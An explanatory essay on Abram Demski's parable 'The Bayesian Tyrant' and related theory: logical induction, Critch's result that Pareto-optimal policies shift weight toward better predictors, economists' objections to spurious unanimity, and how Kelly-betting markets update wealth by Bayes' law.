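# Abram Demski's "The Bayesian Tyrant" on betting, belief and shifting weights

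## What happens in the parable, and what does Demski say it means?

*The Bayesian Tyrant* is a short parable by Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, about a king who sets up a betting market and then orders everyone in it to reason by Bayes' law. Demski published it on 20 August 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. According to LessWrong's index of posts on radical probabilism, it appeared two days after his much longer essay "Radical Probabilism", which argued the underlying case. Demski introduces the story as a parable about the differences between Bayesian updates and logical induction. He concludes that Bayes' law "would be a bad law" and that nobody should require everyone to reason by it.

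Demski disputes the rule that people must always use Bayes' law when they change their beliefs. He does not dispute the law itself, which is a theorem of probability theory.

### Ideas the story relies on

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the harvest fails and nothing otherwise, and sells for 0.30. Someone who thinks failure is 40% likely buys, expecting to gain 0.10 per ticket, while someone who thinks it is 20% likely sells. The price moves until buying and selling balance, and people who consult the market read this price as the market's probability that the harvest will fail.

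A Bayesian update replaces each probability with its old value conditional on what one has observed. Suppose a farmer's prior, the probability held before seeing the season's evidence, is 20% for a grain shortage. The farmer also believes that thin shoots appear in April in 80% of the years that end in shortage and in 20% of the others. The chance of thin shoots followed by a shortage is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of thin shoots followed by a good harvest is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These are equal, so on seeing thin shoots the farmer moves from 20% to 50%. Every number used in this calculation was available before April. A strict Bayesian settles in advance how each possible observation would change their probabilities, and then only needs to see which one occurs.

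Arbitrage is profit from a difference in prices. If a ticket on rain costs 0.60 in one hall and 0.70 in another, a runner who buys in the first and sells in the second keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, even though the person or group taking them finds each one acceptable. A gambler who pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, spends 1.10 to get back 1 and loses 0.10 either way.

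A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts are nearly useless.

The kingdom's constitution comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who in *Futarchy* proposed that a nation vote on values and bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly implied higher expected welfare with the policy than without it. Traders can produce the two estimates by making bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. If bets on a welfare index trade at 104 on condition that the state digs a canal,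 and at 101 on condition that it does not, the state digs the canal. Hanson trusts such prices because people without expertise either stay out or lose their money, while anyone who spots a bias in a price can profit by correcting it. He cites markets that consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. He also concedes that betting markets seem to misprice long shots when trading is expensive, which is a calibration error.

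### The King of Estimor and the Fool

Estimor is an average kingdom until its King reads Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays popularised Bayesian reasoning on LessWrong. The King founds a futarchy in which he is the only voter, and turns the Seer's Hall, once a place of religious prophecy, into a betting market. The old prophets may take part if they bet money. At first this works well. The King uses the market to find the tax rate that brings in the most revenue, and one year the traders foresee a grain shortage early enough for the kingdom to buy grain from its neighbours.

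The King, an expert Bayesian, likes to wander the Hall and question the traders, and some of their answers shock him. Many calculate the Kelly bet, the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, but then bet only a fraction of it, such as 80%. They explain that they may have miscalculated, or that they want smaller swings in their wealth. An ideal Bayesian would not have the first reason, since it reflects doubt about the trader's own arithmetic rather than about the outside world.

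Then the King notices a man who runs in and out of the Hall, bets in haste and leaves with a heavy purse. Demski calls him the Fool. Spies follow him to Dragon's Foot, a tavern that has become an unlicensed gambling den. Under questioning, he explains that he compares the odds at the Hall and the tavern, then bets on an event where the price is low and against it where the price is high. His profit is certain, and he needs no opinion about the events. The King, disgusted that anyone should make money without bringing information to the market, shuts down all other gambling in the kingdom.

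Soon the Fool is winning again, this time without running anywhere. He has kept records of how often events happen at each price, both for the whole market and for individual traders, and has found that events priced at 90% happen about 85% of the time. A ticket for such an event costs 0.90, so a ticket against it costs 0.10. Because the event fails to happen 15% of the time, the ticket against it is worth 0.15 on average, and the Fool's expected gain is 0.05. Unlike with arbitrage, he can lose money on this trade. On any single event he has an 85% chance of losing his 0.10 and a 15% chance of gaining 0.90. Over a hundred such events he pays 10 and collects about 15.

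The Fool knows nothing about grain or weather that the other traders don't. Yet his bets push the price down from 0.90 towards 0.85, which gives the next person to consult the market a more accurate estimate. On Hanson's account of betting markets, he deserves a reward for this service. The King instead concludes that the Fool has exposed the market as irrational, and decides to reform it by decree.

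His Bayesian Law requires every bet to be a Kelly bet on a valid probability estimate. An estimate is valid only if it is a Bayesian update of one the trader registered earlier, so traders must file their priors in advance and state what kinds of information would change their estimates and by how much. The cautious 80% bets are now illegal, and so is any change of mind that a trader did not foresee. Most traders give up, and the few who remain spend their days meticulously feeding data into detailed models of grain and weather.

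The Fool also remains, and he does so well that some of the others leave. His registered prior puzzles the King because it rests entirely on numbers that somebody will post on a tree by Mulberry road. Spies trace the numbers to a secretive group whose meetings they cannot get into, so the King has everyone there arrested for illegal gambling. The Fool protests that nobody gambled. The Law had driven these people out of the Hall, but they kept meeting to compile odds, which he used to bet in the Hall, and he paid them as consultants out of his winnings. The outcasts were free to think however they liked, and the Fool kept to the letter of the Law because he merely updated on what they posted.

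The King orders the guards to take the Fool away. The guards remove their helmets and reveal that they are the Fool's comrades. The outcasts had used their own futarchy to foresee the King's move, and they depose him without bloodshed.

He flees to the next valley, Ludos, where a cousin rules over a kingdom of thriving prediction markets, and asks what he did wrong. The King of Ludos replies that arbitrage between his many markets makes them stronger and that calibration traders correct their biases. Even foolhardy traders are useful, because nobody could profit if no novices lost money on bad bets. He thinks his cousin's main mistake was forgetting the power of betting. He calls it "a truth more fundamental than Bayes' Law" that money flows from the unclever to the clever. Estimor could have safely kept compulsory Kelly betting if it had let traders set their probabilities however they liked.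 If Bayes' law were the correct way to reason, money would have flowed to the traders who excelled at it; if not, it would have gone to others. On this view, nobody has to decide beforehand which method is best.

### Demski's key to the allegory

Logical induction, the other half of Demski's comparison, assigns probabilities to claims that thinking alone could settle, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*, ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. They propose a simulated market instead. Each mathematical sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true, its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for it, and a slow process of proof settles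 one sentence after another. The traders are strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning that the time allowed on each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. If the market always offered "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who bought one share a day would gain 50 cents a day once the sentence was proved. The trader's total gain would grow without limit, while the amount at risk would stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices. The traders need not be Bayesians or hold any beliefs. One example trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, as the Fool did between the Hall and the tavern.

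In a note after the story, Demski explains that the arbitrage between betting halls represents what he calls the outside view, or modest epistemology, in which a reasoner gives weight to other people's judgements and tries to reach agreement with them. He has doubts about including it, because it doesn't exactly happen in logical induction, but he thought it fitted the allegory too well to leave out. He links it to an argument for the common prior assumption, which is that rational agents start from the same prior. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem depends on this assumption to show that such agents cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The argument is that if members of a group have different priors, a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against the group by arbitrage between their beliefs.

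Demski later added a correction. He wrote that the analogy supports only the claim that prices for the same bet in separate markets should converge if the bet ever pays out, which also holds in logical induction. This claim is much weaker. It means that two halls must end up valuing a ticket alike once it has paid, whatever their customers believed at the start, but it doesn't establish whether those customers should have shared a prior.

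Arbitrage within one market is important in logical induction. If the price of a sentence kept dropping below 0.40 and climbing back above 0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 0.20 on every round, for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to show that the prices of a logical inductor must eventually settle. Their market doesn't include the Fool's kind of arbitrage, which is between separate groups of bettors with their own opinions.

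The calibration charts stand for calibration properties, and this match is closer. Garrabrant and colleagues list good calibration among the marks of a good reasoner and derive it from the condition that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Any program that kept records like the Fool's could exploit a lasting gap between prices of 90% and a frequency of 85%.

The Bayesian Law stands for the requirement that all hypotheses, or all traders, update by Bayes' law. In ordinary Bayesian hypothesis testing, each hypothesis makes fixed predictions, and evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted well. As a first step towards logical induction, Demski suggests letting a hypothesis change its probabilities in ways that Bayes' law does not allow. Its probabilities would still have to be coherent at any given time, and the shift of probability between hypotheses would stay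 Bayesian.

Demski sees no reason to suspect that "a meta-level Bayesian would learn to also be an object-level Bayesian", though an admirer of Bayes' law might expect the hypotheses that update by it to win such a contest. When the uncertainty is logical, more thinking can improve a set of probabilities beyond what new evidence does, and a trader who may only update a registered prior can't make that improvement.

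This idea inspired the post, though Demski admits that the allegory did not end up very strongly connected to it. Indeed, no trader in Estimor gets rich by rethinking old evidence. The group behind the tree comes closest, but Demski never describes how its members arrive at their odds.

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, partly as an excuse to promote "Radical Probabilism" again in a possibly more accessible form. Ben Pace, reviewing it for the site's retrospective on 2020, called it fun and gave it +4; his favourites got +9. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that users nominated 400 posts, of which 121 received a review and went on to the final vote. Five years after the parable appeared, *10 Types of LessWrong Post* cited it as an example of didactic fiction.

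A theorem by Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, comes up in the comments, though not in the story or Demski's note on it. Readers there questioned the Dutch book argument for common priors, and one asked why anybody should care about a loss that falls only on a neighbour. Demski granted that the argument was less convincing than other Dutch book arguments. But he replied that two people who sit side by side and disagree should already have bet with each other, leaving no profit for a bookmaker who came later. He called such a pair a Critch coalition. From then on they would bet as if they had a single prior, a mixture of their two, and Critch had proved how the weights in such a mixture must change as evidence comes in.

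## Why would parties with different beliefs give more weight to whoever predicts better?

When two people with different beliefs agree to act as one, they must decide how much weight each of them gets. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer in 1955. He considered a group whose members each maximise expected utility, meaning that they judge a plan by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the group also maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between two plans whenever all its members are, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The weights never change, so a couple who start at 0.6 and 0.4 stay there whatever happens. But as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Harsanyi's framework assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, even if they want different things.

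Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped this assumption. He imagined two parties, such as companies or states, who build a machine to act for both. They must agree beforehand on its policy, a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that when the parties' beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy generally has to shift weight towards the party who better predicted the machine's observations. He developed the result with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), and with Russell and Nishant Desai in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

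### The cake bet

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Both value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to the split, although the total utility they end up with falls from 40 to 30.

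A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this bet, because the cake's colour doesn't affect how it scores the options. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20 whatever r is.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
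| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives Bob all of it | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives Alice all of it | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

The robot could use the colour to break the two ties, but one of the parties would still never get more than half, and no row has 27 for both parties.

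Suppose the weights start equal, and the robot multiplies each by the probability that its owner gave to the colour the robot sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is well above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. By the same arithmetic, Bob gets it if it is green. Milder disagreements need not lead to a bet. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights would move only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake. Both would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

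### Why the weights have to move

The proof uses only basic facts about convex shapes and Bayes' law. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The even split is at (20, 20) and the bet is at (27, 27). The machine can also toss a coin before it starts to choose which of two policies to follow permanently. A fair toss between the split and the bet gives (23.5, 23.5), halfway between them, and weighting the coin gives the other points on the line between them. The same is true of any two achievable points, so the achievable points form a convex shape, meaning one without dents.

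Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper right edge of this shape. Each point on that edge maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, for some pair of non-negative weights. This sum looks like Harsanyi's formula, except that each expectation uses a different set of beliefs.

Critch then rewrites the sum as the problem of a single agent. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on Alice's side with a probability equal to Alice's weight. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. If it lands on Bob's side, the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. An agent who cannot see the coin has an expected utility exactly equal to the weighted sum, so the best policy for this agent is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob. Such an agent should use its observations to work out how the coin landed. By Bayes' law, the probability that it landed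 on Alice's side is proportional to Alice's starting weight times the probability that she gave to those observations. At every step, the machine should therefore choose the action *a* that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here *o* is everything the machine has observed so far, w₁ is Alice's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability she assigned to those observations given the machine's actions, and the last factor is her expected utility by her own updated beliefs. Bob's half of the sum has the same form. The product w₁ · P₁(o), rescaled, is Alice's coalition weight, which is how much the policy counts her expected utility at that moment. If Alice and Bob share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Harsanyi's result is therefore a special case.

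Small differences in accuracy add up quickly. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the machine makes ten observations, each of which had a probability of 0.8 according to Alice and 0.6 according to Bob. Each observation multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 4/3, so she has 0.57 of the total after one, 0.81 after five and about 0.95 after ten. Demski later described this shift in weight as Kelly betting with influence in place of money. Economists had already found something similar. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation of consumption, who survives in the long run depends only on people's beliefs and how heavily they discount the future.

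The machine gives more weight to the utility of whoever predicts better, which is more surprising than if it only paid more attention to their forecasts. Because Alice predicts colours well, she gets more cake, and she would get more of anything else the machine controlled. The machine also doesn't correct Bob's beliefs. To whatever extent it still serves him, it chooses what would be good for him if the world worked as he thinks.

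The two kinds of weight coincide when everyone has the same utility function, as in the King's market, where only the King's values count. The formula then amounts to averaging the parties' beliefs and updating the weights by Bayes' law. Suppose the King has two equally weighted advisers, who put the chance of a grain shortage at 60% and 20%. He acts as though it were 40%. A border dispute then breaks out. The first adviser had given this a probability of 80% and the second 20%, and it changes neither adviser's estimate for the shortage. The weights move to 0.8 and 0.2, and the King now acts as though the chance of a shortage were 52%. Economists also derive such averages from a principle about unanimous preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses this principle, which says that society must respect a unanimous preference if tastes don't differ,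 and explains how it leads to social beliefs that are weighted sums of individual ones.

### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues programmed an agent to follow the rule in FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent earns a reward by reaching a goal square. Their version had two goals and two parties. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. They computed the policy in advance, then ran it both with and without slippery ice.

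Without slippery ice, the agent first headed for goal 2. Party 1 gave each successful move a probability of 1 and party 2 gave it 0.8, so party 2's relative weight fell by a fifth each time. After eight successes it was about 17% of its starting value, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and no later evidence could have restored it. The agent went to goal 2.

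The researchers also tested whether the losing party would be tempted to back out. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if that party were right about the ice. Party 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned at the ninth frame, when Party 2's expected reward fell sharply. Party 1 became pessimistic after the first slip.

Two of the three reviewers in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018) complained that the agent could see its whole situation, although the theory covers agents with only partial information. A richer environment would have made a better demonstration, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. More seriously, the parties were a few lines of code and could not refuse the deal or leave it.

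### What the parties must know, and what they might hide

Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and neither wants to revise their beliefs any further. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, because if one party has private evidence, the other should learn from that party's beliefs.

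In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016, written in 1997), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin gives an example in which averaging people's probabilities leads to the wrong answer. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew white will answer "odd", expecting the other person to have drawn black. If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, which makes the number even, but the average of their probabilities would still favor "odd". If they heard each other's answers, both would change their minds.

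Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, but he leaves the terms of such a trade to future work. In a December 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, he sharply criticized the same kind of assumption in Aumann's agreement theorem. He said people reach perhaps 0.3 on a scale where the theorem requires 1. In his experience, talking longer about a disagreement that seems to persist always uncovers a confusion, a miscommunication or a difference in information. If he is right, few pairs of people meet the conditions of Critch's own theorem either. He also conceded that people change their beliefs merely by thinking, which his model leaves out.

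The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. He will compare any offer with what he could get if the negotiation failed, and Critch's formula doesn't account for that. The formula therefore describes the form of a good agreement, but the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights.

The parties may also lie. Critch lists incentives to exaggerate one's fallback and to misreport one's beliefs among the unsolved problems. The cake example shows that lying can benefit a party, although one of the NeurIPS reviewers reasoned that the rule discourages cheating because a party gains by supplying a model that fits the observations. Suppose the weights start equal and Bob reports his beliefs honestly, while Alice, who is still 90% sure of red, tells the robot that she is only 50% sure.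 If the cake is red, the weights move to 0.83 and 0.17 and Alice gets all of it, as before. If it is green, they move to 0.36 and 0.64, and Bob no longer gets more than half. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob's expectation, by his own beliefs, falls from 27 to 18, less than he would get from an even split.

### Is it a good deal if somebody must be wrong?

Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He told Filan that the result is "not normative" and that the process it describes leads to many bad outcomes. He imagined agreeing to record a podcast with software he assumed was safe, while the host knew that it violated its users' privacy. He would have agreed because of a false belief and been harmed as a result. A machine that follows a Pareto-optimal policy settles a small bet of this kind at every step, so a party who starts with badly mistaken beliefs keeps losing influence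 for as long as the machine runs.

Critch studies such policies because they make cooperation more likely. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 by walking away, they would reject an even split but accept the bet. Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and says he does not know how to balance them. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would want the Pareto-optimal deal, since in practice they often prefer a fairer one.

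Economists have a more basic objection. Mongin calls agreement "spurious" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, and he argues that such agreement gives society no reason to adopt their choice. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Each therefore prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, and they can't both be right. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all favour a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the voters.

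The cake bet is spurious in the same way. Gilboa and colleagues propose that society respect unanimous preferences only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Society's beliefs must then be a weighted sum of individual beliefs, and its utility function a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, giving the whole cake to one person scores 15 and splitting it scores 20, so society would split the cake. *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) uses a looser test, which accepts a deal if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice would need the chance of red to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. An investment in a risky start-up can pass even if the founder is far more optimistic than the investor, since the deal also spreads the founder's risk.

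These economists are partly responding to an impossibility theorem. Mongin explains that if an observer must have one set of probabilities and one utility function, and must also respect every unanimous preference, then under mild conditions the observer has to copy one group member's beliefs or tastes, or no such observer can exist. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that even slight differences in outlook can force a planner to follow only one person's preferences. Critch's machine avoids this result because its priorities depend on what it observes, so it gives more weight to Alice's share when the cake is red. Mongin and Gilboa would instead keep the observer's values fixed and let the observer go against some unanimous preferences.

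Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, questions the grounds for stopping two investors who know that they are trading purely because their beliefs differ, if the trade harms nobody else. He also doubts that enforcement agencies could tell such trades from hedging. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* gives a formal argument that a regulator must allow every trade if its policy meets three conditions: it allows any trade between people with identical beliefs, it allows any set of unrelated trades of this kind taken together, and whenever it allows two unrelated trades together, it also allows each one alone. By contrast, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, propose a measure of welfare for people with differing beliefs by which restrictions on financial markets can be an improvement.

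Duffie's question is hard to answer when both parties understand the bet and can bear the loss. It has less force when a machine keeps betting for them long after they signed the contract, especially if one of them can no longer leave. The spurious unanimity objection concerns what an outsider should endorse, so it doesn't apply to Critch's claim about what the parties themselves would choose.

In Estimor, the King's own decisions largely avoid the problem because they serve a single set of values, and Gilboa and colleagues find unanimity more convincing when people have identical tastes. But the King's traders are in the same position as Alice and Bob, since each wants the money for himself. The King of Ludos was glad to have novices in his markets, and they are the ones who lose by acting on false beliefs.

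## Why does a betting market behave like a Bayesian update?

Critch's rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened. In a market where everyone makes Kelly bets, the traders' wealth shifts by the same rule, even if none of them know Bayes' law.

### Two traders and one ticket

Suppose Alice has 60 and believes the harvest will fail with probability 0.8. Bob has 40 and puts the probability at 0.3. They can trade tickets that pay 1 if the harvest fails. For someone with belief p who faces a price q below p, the Kelly bet is this fraction of their wealth:

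f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Someone whose p is below q bets against the event instead, and the fraction becomes (q − p)/q.

At a price of 0.60, Alice stakes (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4, or half her money, and her 30 buys 50 tickets on the harvest failing. Bob stakes (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, also half, and his 20 buys 50 tickets against failure at 0.40 each. The two orders match, so 0.60 is the market price. If the harvest fails, Alice has 80, which is the 30 she kept plus the 50 her tickets pay, and Bob has 20. If it doesn't, Alice has 30 and Bob has 70.

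A Bayesian who places no bets might think there is a 60% chance that Alice's view of the harvest is right and a 40% chance that Bob's is. If the harvest fails, Alice's view gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and Bob's gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. If it doesn't fail, the weights are 0.12 and 0.28, which rescale to 0.3 and 0.7. In both cases, these are the shares of the money that Alice and Bob end up with.

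Demski explains the match in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* with a bet that looks silly. A bettor can stake a fraction p of their wealth on the event and the remaining 1 − p against it, instead of staking f and keeping the rest. Alice would put 48 on failure, which buys 80 tickets, and 12 against it, which buys 30, so she ends up with 80 or 30, as before. Both methods always multiply a bettor's wealth by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

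Demski then pictures everyone laying their money on the two sides of a table, one for harvest failure and one against. Alice puts 48 on failure and 12 against, while Bob puts 12 on failure and 28 against. When the harvest fails, they divide the whole 100, including the losing 40, in the ratio of their bets on failure, 48 to 12. A Bayesian updates hypotheses the same way, dropping the probability each one gave to what did not happen and rescaling the rest. Before the harvest, 60 of the 100 is on failure, so the price of a bet on failure is 0.6, the average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs weighted by their wealth.

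Kelly bettors give up some expected profit for this. If Alice spent all her money on tickets at 0.60, she would expect to finish with 80 instead of 70. But if she staked everything on ten bets like this in a row, her chance of having any money left would be about 11%.

### How well does the market learn?

Economists and computer scientists worked out this connection before Demski's post. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that for any number of Kelly bettors, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and their bets redistribute wealth by Bayes' law. They assumed that an auctioneer matches the orders without taking a cut, and that traders ignore their own effect on the price and learn nothing from the price itself. These assumptions are more plausible for a crowd than for two people, who would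 probably haggle over the price.

The market price adjusts to outcomes even if the traders' beliefs don't change. Suppose the same bet comes up again next year, and neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind. If the harvest failed this year, Alice now has 80% of the money and the price opens at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If it didn't fail, the price opens at 0.45.

Beygelzimer and colleagues used log loss to measure how well the market price predicts events. A forecaster who gave probability x to what happened has a loss of ln(1/x), which is large when the forecaster was confident and wrong. If the harvest fails, Alice's loss is 0.22, Bob's is 1.20 and the market's is 0.51. They proved that, over any number of events, the market's total loss exceeds a given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money.

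The proof works because no trader can own more than all the money. A trader's share grows by a factor of *e* raised to the market's total loss minus the trader's own. After one failed harvest, the market's loss exceeds Alice's by 0.29, and her share has grown by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8. Since her share can't exceed 1, the market's total loss can never exceed hers by more than ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. If a hundred traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most 4.6, which averages less than 0.005 per event over a thousand events.

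This guarantee holds no matter how traders make their forecasts, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. But it is only relative to the market's own traders, so if they all forecast poorly, the price may be a poor forecast too.

In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave a hundred Kelly bettors equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, then had them bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far. In a run where the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors at that point were those with beliefs near 2/3. The spread of wealth across beliefs matched the distribution a Bayesian would reach by starting with every probability equally likely and updating on the same 15 rounds.

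The King of Ludos said that money flows from the unclever to the clever. The theory supports this for Kelly bettors, but it is less reliable when people size their bets in other ways. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that a Kelly bettor comes to dominate others whose log loss is equal or worse, but may also take money from better forecasters who size their bets badly, which can make the market price less accurate. They therefore suggest that prediction markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

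### Betting 80% of Kelly

The traders who shocked the King of Estimor staked only a set fraction of the Kelly amount, such as 80%. If Alice and Bob both do this, the price stays at 0.60 because their orders shrink by the same proportion, but less money changes hands.

| | Alice, if the harvest fails | Bob, if the harvest fails | Alice, if it doesn't | Bob, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
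| 80% of Kelly | 76 | 24 | 36 | 64 |

If Alice alone bet a smaller fraction of Kelly, the price would also fall to about 0.57, closer to Bob's view, because each trader's belief counts in proportion to their wealth times the fraction of Kelly they bet.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that real bettors usually hold back for the same reasons the King's traders gave. They also point out that betting 80% of Kelly is the same as betting full Kelly on a belief that has moved a fifth of the way to the market price. For Alice, that belief is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, and a full Kelly bet on it leaves her with 76 if she wins and 36 if she loses.

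A Bayesian can have good reason to move their beliefs towards the market price. If Alice's belief rests on 40 past harvests and she thinks the market price reflects 10 others, then under standard assumptions she should give her own view 80% of the weight (40/50). So the caution that the King took for irrationality might have been a sensible use of other people's information. In one online sports forecasting contest the researchers cite, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

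But a market no longer updates by Bayes' law when its traders bet only a fraction of Kelly. When a reader of Demski's post suggested that it would work just as well if everybody bet the same fraction, Demski replied that only the first price would be right. After a failed harvest, Alice holds 76% of the money instead of the 80% she would hold under full Kelly betting, so next year's price opens at 0.68 instead of 0.70. In a second simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues had a hundred traders bet only 20% of Kelly. The price kept swinging long after the frequency of the event had settled. It behaved like an average that gives more weight to recent rounds, in which a result 17 rounds old counts about half as much as the latest.

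Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, splits a cautious bettor, Alice, in two to show why she departs from Bayes' law. One part has 48 of her 60 and bets full Kelly on her own view, while the other has 12 and defers to the market by never betting. After a failed harvest they have 64 and 12. A Bayesian weighing her own view against the market's would keep those proportions, giving her own view about 84% of the weight. If Alice returns to 80% for the next bet, she effectively moves 3.2 from the part that was right to the part that defers to the market. Garrabrant finds this not entirely crazy for someone who doesn't fully trust their own reasoning. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose that traders instead raise the fraction of full Kelly they bet when they are right and lower it when they are wrong. A trader who starts by giving equal weight to their own view and the market's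 can then lose at most half their wealth.

### A bookmaker between Alice and Bob

Before Alice and Bob have traded with each other, a bookmaker offers to sell Alice a ticket on failure for 0.75. She accepts because she thinks it is worth 0.80. The bookmaker then buys the same ticket from Bob for 0.35, and Bob agrees because he thinks it is worth 0.30. If the harvest fails, Alice gains 0.25 and Bob loses 0.65. If it doesn't, Alice loses 0.75 and Bob gains 0.35. Either way, they lose a combined 0.40 to the bookmaker.

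This is the Dutch book that Demski mentioned as an argument for common priors. Neither trader has made a bet that is certain to lose, so the argument works only if they have a reason to care about their joint loss. When a reader doubted that a neighbour's loss mattered, Demski answered that the two might be partners who sometimes need to cooperate, and that a coalition is weaker if its members can't act as one.

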